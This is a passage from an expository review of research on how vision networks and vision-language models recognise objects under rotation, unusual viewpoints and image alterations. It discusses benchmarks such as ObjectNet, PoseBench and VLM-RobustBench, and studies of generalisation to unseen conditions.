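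They also argue that the selection was hardly adversarial, since EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. That rate answers the objection that such failures are very rare, but poses that fooled EfficientNet make up 45 of the 96 rotated pictures, or 47%. The five networks scored 54.2% on those poses. Weighting them at 14.5% and the other rotated pictures at 85.5%, to match random poses, would raise the networks' average from 67% to about 76%. People would still rank above the vision networks, but the size of the gap in the table partly reflects how the team chose the poses.

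### What people need the time for

With unlimited time, people took two seconds on average to answer. In the timed version, the picture appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares to interrupt further processing of the image. The two names appeared only after the squares.

Rotating the objects lowered people's accuracy by 20 points when they saw the picture for 40 milliseconds, by about 10 points at 150 milliseconds, and not at all without a time limit. The improvement from 150 milliseconds to unlimited time may not be due to time alone, because in the unlimited version the names were on the screen with the picture and people had already seen the same pictures once, though the team expected the earlier glimpse to matter little. The 40 and 150 millisecond versions did not differ in these ways, and accuracy on rotated objects rose from 69.8%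 to 88.4% between them.

Ollikka and colleagues list three things the brain might be doing with the extra time. It might be collecting more evidence from a noisy signal. Later stages of the visual system might be sending signals back to earlier ones, which previous research suggests happens after roughly the first 80 milliseconds. Or the visual system might be exchanging signals with other parts of the brain, though this probably starts too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Older experiments also found that people take longer to name a drawing the further it is from upright, as if they had to rotate it mentally.

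Failing to recognise a rotated object at a glance doesn't show that the viewer lacks the category. The 12 people who scored 88.4% after a 150-millisecond glimpse scored 98.9% when they could look for longer, so they already knew what a corkscrew was. The same caution applies to the five vision networks, which have only the equivalent of a glimpse. They pass each picture through their layers once and use the same amount of computation on an easy picture as on a hard one. If recognising a rotated corkscrew takes extra steps, such a network could have learned a good deal about corkscrews and still fail because it can't take those steps.

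The parallel between people and networks is limited. When people recognise an object after a longer look, that is evidence that they know the category. The networks were given no equivalent of a longer look, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had learned the category but couldn't apply it, or had learned only its usual views.

Most of the vision-language models beat the vision networks. A longer look at the picture may explain this, because these models read both names before answering and could in principle check each one against the picture. But they also had different training data, and their developers have published too little about it to separate the two explanations.

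### Similar scores, different mistakes

People given 40 milliseconds to look and the vision networks scored nearly the same on rotated objects, 69.8% and 67.1%. To test whether the networks see roughly as a hurried person does, Ollikka and colleagues compared which pictures each got wrong, using the same chance-corrected agreement score as Geirhos and colleagues. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time, independently, agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the pictures. If they instead agree on 79%, the score is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. Each person had seen only a third of the rotated pictures, so the team combined people in groups of three to cover the full set.

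The networks' responses matched one another's significantly more than they matched people's. The other five networks were 26 points less accurate on the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified, but people were no less accurate on them, even when they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds. Accuracy on these poses also fell by 18 points for GPT-4o and 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by less than 5 for the two Gemini models.

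The reason may be that people rely on structure and networks on detail, which Ollikka and colleagues infer from individual pictures. The vision networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people saw from the overall structure that it couldn't be one. People shown a picture for 40 milliseconds had trouble with a jellyfish that had the general shape and colour of a lampshade, but the networks got it right, probably from the fine pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture and structure separately. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a later comparison of people and models, found that vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, though on distorted pictures rather than rotated objects.

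### Views that hide the object

A painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line, so a viewer can't tell what it depicts. Researchers call this an accidental view: the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its three-dimensional structure. Like a picture that is too dark, an accidental view can lack the information needed to identify the object.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for such views in the features of nine vision models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They gave each view v an instability score, the average difference between its features f(v) and those of the neighbouring views u:

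instability(v) = (1/n) × Σ_u d(f(v), f(u)),

where n is the number of neighbours and d measures how far apart two lists of features are. A high score means that moving the camera slightly changes the features a lot. The bus shows why accidental views should score highly. Near the end-on view, a few degrees of rotation bring a whole side into sight.

The team counted the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable and used an automatic method to sort them into two groups. One group contained mostly accidental views, and the other contained views that seemed merely rare in the training data, such as a mattress seen from the front, which one model described as a computer. The sorting was rough, with labels that matched a human annotator's for 78% of views on average and for only 69% when the method used CLIP's features.

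The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent on two collections. The first has 3D models of household products, each rendered from 72 directions, and the second has the same kind of walk-around videos that Abbas and Deny used. "Names" means zero-shot classification. "Trained layer" means the team trained one final layer on CLIP's features with labelled pictures of other objects.

| View | Products, names | Products, trained layer | Videos, names | Videos, trained layer |
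|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.2 | 89.6 | 78.6 | 98.8 |
| Rare | 22.5 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 95.2 |
| Accidental | 0.8 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 77.5 |

(Many product categories overlap, which lowers the first column. When the right name only has to be among the top five, those scores are 68.7%, 42.6% and 3.0%.)

On accidental views of products, the same features gave 0.8% when matched with category names and 63.2% with the extra layer. CLIP's image network had evidently kept some information about the category that matching with names did not use. The extra layer had trained on pictures from all directions, however, so the 63.2% does not measure accuracy on unfamiliar views. The layer may have learned, for instance, that a thin vertical strip in a product catalogue is usually a picture frame, which would let it guess the category sensibly without recognising the particular object.

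The models agreed on accidental views much more than on rare ones. For each pair of models, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the number of views that both put in a group by the number that at least one did. This ratio averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. That makes sense, because an accidental view depends on the object's shape and the camera's position, while a view is rare only relative to a model's training data. A fair test of pose would leave out accidental views, or at least report them separately.

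### Whether features keep the pose

A network can ignore pose either by discarding the information early on or by keeping it and giving the same category whatever the pose. In *PoseBench* (November 2026), Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian tested how much pose information survives in 31 versions of ten kinds of vision model, including CLIP, DINOv2 and the newer DINOv3.

One study rendered 162 pictures of each of 125 objects at known rotations. It then used another picture of the same object as a query, found the five rendered pictures with the most similar features, and measured how far their rotations were from the query's. When the query was a rendered picture, 7.7% of the matches were more than 90 degrees off, compared with 44.2% when it was a real photograph. Picking rotations at random would give about 82% for an object without symmetry. The features therefore carry information about pose, although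 none of the models was trained to capture it, but changes in light, background and visibility obscure much of that information.

The best layer to use depends on the type of image. For rendered queries, 22 of the 31 models did best about 45% of the way through their layers, and the last layer was almost never best. For photographs, the best layer usually came later, about 70% of the way through or at the end. Yeasmin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the middle layers are most specific about pose and the later ones are less sensitive to appearance. Size hardly mattered among the best models. The smallest DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, did as well on photographs as a DINOv2 with 1.1 billion.

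PoseBench doesn't test whether models can name objects, so a model that scores well on it may or may not recognise an upside-down chair. It does show that most of the models' features still contain information about pose after training. If these models recognise categories consistently across poses, it is because later processing ignores that information.

Other work suggests that later processing can also make good use of it. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, gave people and models three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of a different object, and asked for the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9. DINOv2 scored 28.5 when its answer was taken to be the picture whose features were least similar to the others. VGGT is a network that takes DINOv2's features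 as input and has learned to predict depth and camera position from several views of a scene. It scored 83.0 with no training on this task.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because VGGT's answers came from its confidence in matching points between pictures, not from the similarity of features. The pictures on which VGGT was least confident were also the hardest for people, who got 63.0% of them right, compared with 92.5% of those on which it was most confident. Matching two views of a chair doesn't require knowing that it is a chair, so these results are evidence about shape, not categories. Still, they show that networks trained on pictures don't inevitably fail to connect two views of an object.

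### Tests of newer models

The models compared with people date from 2024 or earlier, and no later model seems to have a published score for naming objects in deliberately unusual poses. Gemini 1.5's near-human result is therefore the most recent of its kind and a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would perform. Studies from 2025 and 2026 address related questions instead.

Some benchmarks test whether a model can identify the rotation itself. *RotBench* (2025) showed models pictures turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked for the angle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right at all three angles for only five of the 50 pictures in its smaller set. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tests rotation in depth, using 73 objects and nine angles between 0 and 180 degrees. It excludes objects such as vases, which look the same from every side. Neither benchmark measures accuracy loss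 in the sense used for classifiers, because a model can recognise a sofa without being able to tell how far it has turned.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) comes closer, because it has models mark which pixels belong to objects such as a sink or a toilet. Performance typically declined as the viewpoint moved away from the reference views. DINOv3 and CLIP were among the most robust, while SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, performed much worse at extreme angles.

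*4MT-VLM* (September 2026) tests whether a vision-language model that has studied a place from one viewpoint can identify it from another. Larger models were better at identifying the place from the original viewpoint. But after a turn of 45 degrees or more, none of 14 open-weight models, with between 1 and 235 billion parameters, got more than 31% right, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy was lowest at 135 degrees, at 15%, and rose to 23% at 180 degrees. However, this task is harder than naming a category, because a kitchen seen from the far wall is still recognisable as a kitchen even if it is hard to tell which kitchen it is.

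## ObjectNet and the effect of larger training sets

Researchers can render an object in any pose, but renderings aren't photographs, and people rarely post photographs of objects in unusual poses, such as upside-down mugs. To collect such photographs for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in unusual poses at home. Their test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 household categories. ImageNet includes 113 of these categories, so researchers can test an ImageNet-trained network on them without further training.

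### Photographs taken to instructions

For each photograph, the team's software randomly chose one of four kinds of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera positions (above, to the side or 45 degrees in between) and one of 50 rotations, which makes 600 possible combinations. Each category has about 160 photographs, so it lacks most of these combinations.

The worker picked an object from a list of ten. No example picture was shown, since it might have led workers to choose similar objects. The phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from the object's usual position to the required one. The worker posed the object to match and lined it up with the box on the screen. Workers could get within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation.

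Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and discarded about 48% of the photographs. In 23% of the photographs, a worker who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The team told checkers to reject only clear violations, so that the test wouldn't favour pictures that people find easy. A few of the remaining objects are therefore hard for anyone to recognise.

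ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model. Each photograph has a one-pixel red border, which helps researchers find copies in other collections.

ObjectNet mainly tests pose and setting, because its instructions didn't cover lighting and some categories still tend to have particular colours. The team left lighting for a future version.

### The original loss

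The team tested six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 categories. Newer networks did better on both, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right.

To find the cause of the drop in accuracy, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy within each object category. They then averaged the accuracies across categories at each rank, and found a 15-point difference between the best and worst ranks. The same procedure gave differences of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, and they concluded that the three factors together explain much of the drop.

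Ranking rooms within each category exaggerates these differences, because some room would score highest by chance even if the room had no effect. Suppose ResNet-152 were 29% accurate on every category in every room. With about 41 photographs per category and room, the best room would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average. For the three viewpoints, the gap due to chance would be about 10 points. Real categories differ in difficulty, which lowers both figures somewhat, but most of the reported effect of the room could still be chance. Using half of the photographs to rank the rooms and the other half to measure accuracy would have avoided the problem.

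In a second experiment, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to ObjectNet's licence to retrain ResNet-152's last layer on some of the photographs. Training on eight per category raised accuracy on the shared categories from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 per category raised it only to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per category had typically added about 37 points. They take this as evidence that the difficulty comes from the varied conditions, and not from some peculiarity of the photographs that a network could quickly learn. But they retrained only the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much a network could learn from ObjectNet if all its layers could adapt.

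### Clutter or pose?

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks were trained mostly on pictures of one object, while ObjectNet's photographs often show several. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared categories and tested six networks on the cropped pictures.

Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. However, Borji wrote his own code because the original was unavailable, and his scores on the full photographs were lower than the published ones. Compared with the published scores, cropping recovered about 10 to 15 points of the 40-to-45-point loss. Borji calculated that adding 30 points to the best published results would still leave a gap of at least 15 points.

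The accuracy recovered by cropping can't be attributed to removing clutter alone, because cropping also enlarges the object, centres it and cuts away most of the room, which Barbu and colleagues had varied on purpose. Pose doesn't explain all of the remaining loss either. Borji found photographs with wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, a printer in dim light, and pet food containers that he could identify only by reading the label.

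Cropping can also help when there is no shift at all. In a follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) trained and tested a small network on ten categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It scored 66.9% on full pictures, 78.0% on cropped ones and 80.3% when he also blacked out the background. Each version of the network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture, so the 11-point gain from cropping didn't come from removing unfamiliar clutter. If cropping would also raise accuracy on ImageNet, comparing cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet ones understates the remaining gap.

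The two teams disagree about whether ObjectNet is cluttered. Barbu and colleagues describe its objects as centred and rarely hidden, often against fairly plain backgrounds. Borji thought its photographs contained more objects than ImageNet's, but in 2020 he hadn't counted them.

Clutter should affect object detectors less, since they draw a box around each object they find and then name it. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) tested the detector EfficientDet on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs in 29 categories shared with COCO. Its average precision was 51.2% on COCO and 23.9% on ObjectNet. For large objects alone, it fell from 64.8% to 24.7%, so small objects don't explain the drop.

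Two problems weaken this evidence for pose. Borji labelled only one object per photograph, so a detector can be penalised for correctly finding a laptop beside the labelled mug. The categories also match only loosely, with coffee tables standing in for dining tables and briefcases for suitcases. Better evidence is that networks also fail on rendered objects with nothing else in the picture. Pose very probably explains part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet, but none of these experiments shows how much.

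### Scores since then

The 2019 results are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced a family of models from Meta that match pictures with text, as CLIP does. The largest scored 88.2% on the shared ObjectNet categories in zero-shot classification. The table compares it with some of the other models in the paper. Resolution is the width of the input picture in pixels.

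| Model | Training pictures | Resolution | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 categories | ObjectNet, all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, smallest | 5.4 billion | 224 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| Perception Encoder, middle | 5.4 billion | 336 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 5.4 billion | 448 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 10 billion | 384 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
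| BASIC | 6.6 billion | 224 | 85.7 | 82.3 | not given |
| EVA-18B | 2 billion | 224 | 83.8 | 82.2 | not given |
| EVA-18B, larger pictures | 2 billion | 336 | 83.9 | 83.6 | not given |

The largest Perception Encoder scores higher on part of ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean ObjectNet's pictures are easier. That part has only 113 possible answers, all household objects, while ImageNet has 1,000, including five kinds of turtle. The same model's score drops to 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet categories, some of which are also hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and hand towels.

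Errors in ImageNet's labels also lower its scores. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2 scored 85.0% on the original validation set and 92.9% on a cleaner version. To measure these models' accuracy loss fairly, we would need their scores on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 categories, with the models choosing from the same 113 names. Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy on the same categories for this reason.

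Comparing models is safer, because the categories are the same for all of them. The largest Perception Encoder is 7 points more accurate than the smallest on ImageNet and 16 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Its odds of being right are 1.6 times the smallest model's on ImageNet and 2.9 times on ObjectNet. So performance on ObjectNet improves considerably more than the gain on ImageNet would suggest.

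More training pictures can't explain this difference, since all three models used the same 5.4 billion. The largest model has about 20 times as many parameters in its image network as the smallest, and its input pictures are twice as wide. Picture size seems to matter more for ObjectNet than for ImageNet. When EVA-18B's input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, its ObjectNet score rose by 1.4 points and its ImageNet score by only 0.1. This may be the same effect that Borji got by cropping, since both changes give the network more pixels of the object.

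The size of the training set also doesn't predict the scores well across the table. EVA-18B and BASIC score nearly the same on ObjectNet at the same resolution, although BASIC had more than three times as many training pictures. EVA-18B's much larger network may make up for the difference. BASIC slightly beats the largest Perception Encoder on ImageNet but trails it by 6 points on ObjectNet. Even EVA-18B's 2 billion pictures, though, are more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. Models trained on web-scale data score much higher on ObjectNet than the networks of 2018 did, but they also differ in design, size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

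Bolya and colleagues isolated the effect of data augmentation by keeping the training set fixed at 2.3 billion images and adding heavy random cropping, random changes in brightness and saturation, and mirror images. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 2.4 points, while the average over six test sets, including ObjectNet, rose by 0.7.

Further training can also lower accuracy on ObjectNet. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) further trained a CLIP model on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web pictures. With the paper's own method, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.6% on ImageNet and from 44.2% to 49.0% on sketches, but fell from 54.7% to 51.0% on ObjectNet. Two other training methods lowered the ObjectNet score by nearly as much, so the paper's method probably isn't the cause. A likely explanation is that most of the added pictures showed objects from conventional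 angles, and the model lost some of its ability to recognise objects from other angles.

Later scores for other models are lower. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 79.2% for an image network with 532 million parameters. It also gives 78.0% for what appears to be a model for which Bolya and colleagues report 79.6%, so differences of a point or two between papers may come from the testing procedure. Perception Encoder's 0.2-point lead over SigLIP 2 is therefore too small to show which model is better, and a newer model may well have scored higher than both.

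Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues. They were asked which objects were present in the scene, which is a different task from choosing one name for the picture. A person who listed both the mug and the laptop presumably got credit whichever one was the label. But the people had no list of 113 names to choose from. The 7-point gap between the largest Perception Encoder and these people is therefore only a rough guide to how far models remain behind humans.

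### What the ImageNet variants mix together

Papers usually report ObjectNet alongside four test sets with ImageNet's categories: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions). *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A and describes ImageNet-Sketch as 50,000 hand-drawn black-and-white sketches. The table shows scores for the smallest and largest Perception Encoder.

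| Test set | Categories | What differs from ordinary ImageNet | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | nothing | 78.4 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | new photographs, somewhat harder to label | 71.7 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | drawing style, with no colour and little texture | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | style, material, texture and often colour | 88.7 | 96.5 |
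| ImageNet-A | 200 | whatever made standard models fail, possibly light, pose, size or setting | 62.4 | 92.6 |
| ObjectNet | 113 | rotation, viewpoint and room, with light and clutter uncontrolled | 71.9 | 88.2 |

Only ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch have all 1,000 categories, so only their scores can be subtracted from the ImageNet score to give a reasonable accuracy loss. For the largest model, the loss is 5.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 8.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) calls the sketches a strong shift in style, and they are the hardest of the six sets for this model. The 2020 study of ImageNet-V2 showed that, for earlier networks, much of the loss on that set can come from how the pictures were selected.

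The model has a fifth as many categories to choose from on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet, so its score of 96.5% doesn't mean that it classifies paintings more accurately than photographs. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that older models misclassified, so a model that makes different mistakes will score higher on it even if it makes just as many on ordinary photographs. This may account for some of the 30-point difference between the smallest and the largest model.

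None of these sets shows how much accuracy falls when only the light, colour or angle changes. A tattoo of a dog differs from a photograph of one in colour, texture and outline. To measure each effect separately, a tester has to change one thing at a time.

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tests vision-language models by applying 49 kinds of alteration to pictures that accompany multiple-choice questions. It uses 42 of them at three strengths and the other seven at one, for a total of 133 settings.

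They tested 11 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The main results are averages over nine of these, which answered directly without reasoning first. The questions were 869 from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which rely more on knowledge and reasoning. These are the accuracy losses in points for the seven single-strength alterations:

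| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Equalised brightness levels | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 10.3 | 4.2 |

For comparison, Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the picture. Accuracy on MMBench fell by an average of 46.7 points, from about 88% to about 41%. Greyscale therefore removes about 7% of the accuracy that the picture contributes, and the top-to-bottom flip removes about 22%. On MMMU-Pro, removing the picture lowers accuracy by only 11.9 points, so small losses on that benchmark are weak evidence of how well a model handles altered pictures.

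The effect of darkening is unclear. At its strongest, it multiplies brightness by a tenth, which would turn the mustard pixel (204, 153, 51) into roughly (20, 15, 5). The paper reports an average loss on MMBench of 1.6 points across all nine models in one place, and of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models in another. Both can be right only if the other six models lost about 0.4 points on average, which is hard to believe because darkening turned more of their right answers into wrong ones than it did for the Qwen models. Either loss is modest. The test also darkens a finished file, so it leaves out the noise and blur of a photograph taken at night.

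The paper doesn't list separate average losses on MMBench for shifted hues (up to 90 degrees) or rotation in the picture plane (up to 30 degrees), but its other results show how large they could be. Only three alterations at full strength lowered the average score more than the top-to-bottom flip did. Neither hue shift nor rotation was among them, so each lowered it by at most 10.3 points. Neither was among the five most harmful alterations for the largest Qwen model, so each lowered that model's score by at most 5.7 points.

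Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The most harmful alterations were enlarging the picture by interpolating between pixels, which lowered accuracy by up to 34 points, and distorting it as if it were rubber. Even mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. The researchers suspect that such changes disrupt the small square patches that these models divide a picture into, whereas changes in brightness or colour leave each patch's layout intact.

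The conclusion seems right for blur and distortion, but it is less secure for the flips, because the questions and expected answers stayed the same when the picture changed. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right and reverses any writing in it. If a question asks which side the mug is on, the old answer is now wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour. These changes are non-semantic for the question "what is this?" but not for every question in MMBench. A loss of 6.9 points from mirroring therefore doesn't show that the models are worse at recognising mirrored objects. Counting only questions whose answers the change doesn't affect, as Liang and colleagues did for colour, would give a fairer figure.

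Reasoning before answering didn't help here. Averaged over all 133 settings on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points when it answered directly and 3.2 when it reasoned step by step. A version trained to reason at length lost 3.0. GPT-4o, by contrast, had done much better on recoloured pictures when it reasoned first. The two tests use different models and measures, but the kind of damage may also matter, because strong blur and distortion may destroy the outlines that recolouring leaves intact for a model to reason about.

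## Whether models learn the category or only cover more conditions

Models trained on billions of web pictures score higher on ObjectNet because they recognise objects in conditions where earlier models failed. One explanation is abstraction, meaning that the model has learned features that identify a mug in any light and from any side, so it can recognise one even in conditions absent from its training pictures. The other is coverage, meaning that its training pictures already included mugs in nearly all the conditions that the tests use. Both would produce a high score, so an ordinary benchmark can't distinguish between them.

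Researchers can separate them by keeping a condition out of training. Suppose a model trained only on midday photographs names 60% of objects at dusk correctly, and one trained on every kind of light names 90% (invented figures). A third model then trains on every kind of light except dusk. If the variety teaches it that light doesn't matter, it should score about 90%. If it has to learn each kind of light separately, it should score about 60%. For scores in between, a useful measure is the share of the gap that the third model closes:

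share = (condition withheld − narrow training) / (full training − narrow training).

A score of 75% would close half the gap.

### Coloured digits

Ordinary training doesn't automatically favour the category over the condition. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built an example from handwritten digits in which it favours the condition:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
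2. Switch a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour each digit red if its label is now 1 and green if it is 0, then switch the colour of a random share of the digits. This share is 20% in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set.

A rule that uses only shape is right whenever step 2 didn't change the label, which is 75% of the time in all three sets. A rule that uses only colour is right whenever step 3 didn't change the colour, which is 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets and 10% in the test set. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of these two rules and three trained networks.

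| Rule or network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85 (80 and 90) | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary network, greyscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Arjovsky and colleagues' method | 70.8 | 66.9 |

The ordinary network mostly followed colour, which predicted the training labels better than shape did. Shape and colour point to different labels on 32.5% of the training digits, and colour matches the label on 65% of those. No rule based on shape and colour can average more than 85% on new digits of this kind, so the network's 87.4% training accuracy suggests that it also memorised some of its training pictures.

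The network failed because colour was correlated with the label in training, even though every digit appeared in both colours. If the colours had been random, predicting the label from colour would have been 50% accurate, and ordinary training would have favoured shape. Training on more conditions teaches a network to ignore them only if they vary independently of the category.

Arjovsky and colleagues' method relies on colour being 80% reliable in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape is 75% reliable in both. It penalises a network whenever making it more or less confident would reduce its error in one of the sets. A network that follows colour with 85% confidence incurs the penalty because it is too confident for one set and not confident enough for the other. A network that follows shape with 75% confidence avoids the penalty because that confidence is right for both sets.

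*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later found that the method failed on variants of the task, most visibly where colour, not the digit, had the stable link to the label. In another variant, from *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method did no better than ordinary training, while removing the colour worked perfectly. But this requires knowing beforehand that colour is irrelevant.

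### Unseen pairings of object and viewpoint

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) withheld certain views of certain objects from training. One of their datasets has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, which makes 36 pairings. They withheld six pairings, with each vehicle and each direction appearing in exactly one of them. A network might therefore never see a bus from the side during training, though it would see buses from other directions and tanks from the side.

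They then varied how many of the other 30 pairings the network trained on, keeping the total at 70,000 pictures, or about 3,900 per pairing with 18 pairings and about 2,300 with all 30. As the number of pairings grew, accuracy on the withheld ones rose substantially, while accuracy on the familiar ones fell somewhat. The same happened with rendered cars and with digits in different positions and sizes. Because the number of pictures stayed the same, the gain came from their variety.

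Madan and colleagues found good evidence that the networks did more than match each picture to the nearest familiar view. More pairings make training more likely to include a view close to the withheld one, which could be a simpler explanation for the rise in accuracy. To test this explanation, they started with the closest viewpoints and added more and more distant ones, and accuracy still rose.

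However, the gain can't all be credited to better object naming. The reported score combines accuracy at naming the object with accuracy at naming the viewpoint, and the two didn't always rise consistently when measured separately. More pairings also mean more views of each vehicle, five directions instead of three in the example above, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network learned about side views of buses from side views of tanks or from other views of buses.

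Inside the networks, Madan and colleagues looked for units that respond to one category whatever the viewpoint. They scaled each unit's average activity to run from 0 to 1 and calculated two scores:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b), invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest),

where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred category and b its average for the others. The highest and lowest values are its activity for the preferred category across viewpoints. A unit that averages 0.8 for buses and 0.2 for other vehicles has a selectivity of 0.6. If its activity for buses ranges from 0.6 to 1 as the bus turns, its invariance is also 0.6. The geometric mean of the two scores rose with the number of pairings, much as accuracy did. This is what abstraction should look like inside a network, although the evidence is a correlation.

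They also compared one network that learned both tasks with a separate network for each task. The single network did as well or slightly better on familiar pairings, but the separate networks did far better on withheld ones. A developer who tested only familiar pairings would have had no reason to choose the separate networks.

### From common categories to rare ones

A network that has learned to ignore rotation in one character ought to ignore it in every character. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, using 49 handwritten Japanese characters. Their training sets had 7,864 pictures each, with 4,828 of the most common character and only five of the rarest. The researchers rotated every picture by a random angle. In two other versions, they changed the background brightness or the stroke thickness instead.

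To measure invariance, they compared the network's probabilities for a test picture, p, with those for an altered copy, q:

D = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

D is 0 if the alteration changes nothing. If the probabilities of two characters go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, D is 0.23.

For all three alterations, the average D was larger for rarer characters. Showing the rare characters more often in the later part of training reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The trend also remained when every character had the same number of original pictures and the common ones differed only in having more altered copies. The networks had apparently learned to ignore rotation for the characters they had often seen rotated, which is close to what we would expect if training only covered more conditions.

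The training set contained enough information to do better. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network, without category labels, to imitate the alterations, and used it to produce more versions of the rare characters. In the version with varied backgrounds, this raised average per-character accuracy from 42.2% to 50.0%. On German traffic signs, which appear in varied light, the accuracy of the best combination of methods rose from 77.3% to 81.4%. Accuracy did not improve on a collection of 8,142 species, where Zhou and colleagues suspect that the imitating network was too weak.

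The two studies are compatible. Madan and colleagues trained their networks on every vehicle equally often and from several sides, while Zhou and colleagues' rarest characters had five pictures each. Generalisation seems to depend on how varied the training images of the category itself are. Both studies used small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show how much a network trained on web-scale data would carry over from other categories to a rare one.

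### Removing the pictures most like the test

CLIP, which matches pictures with text, did much better on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet. An obvious possible reason is that its training data included similar pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. CLIP was right on 69% of the sketches with near-copies in LAION-400M and on 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

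They then trained CLIP again without the web pictures most similar to the test sketches. For each sketch, they used CLIP's own features to find the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every web picture that was closer to the sketch than that one. The remaining collection was no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

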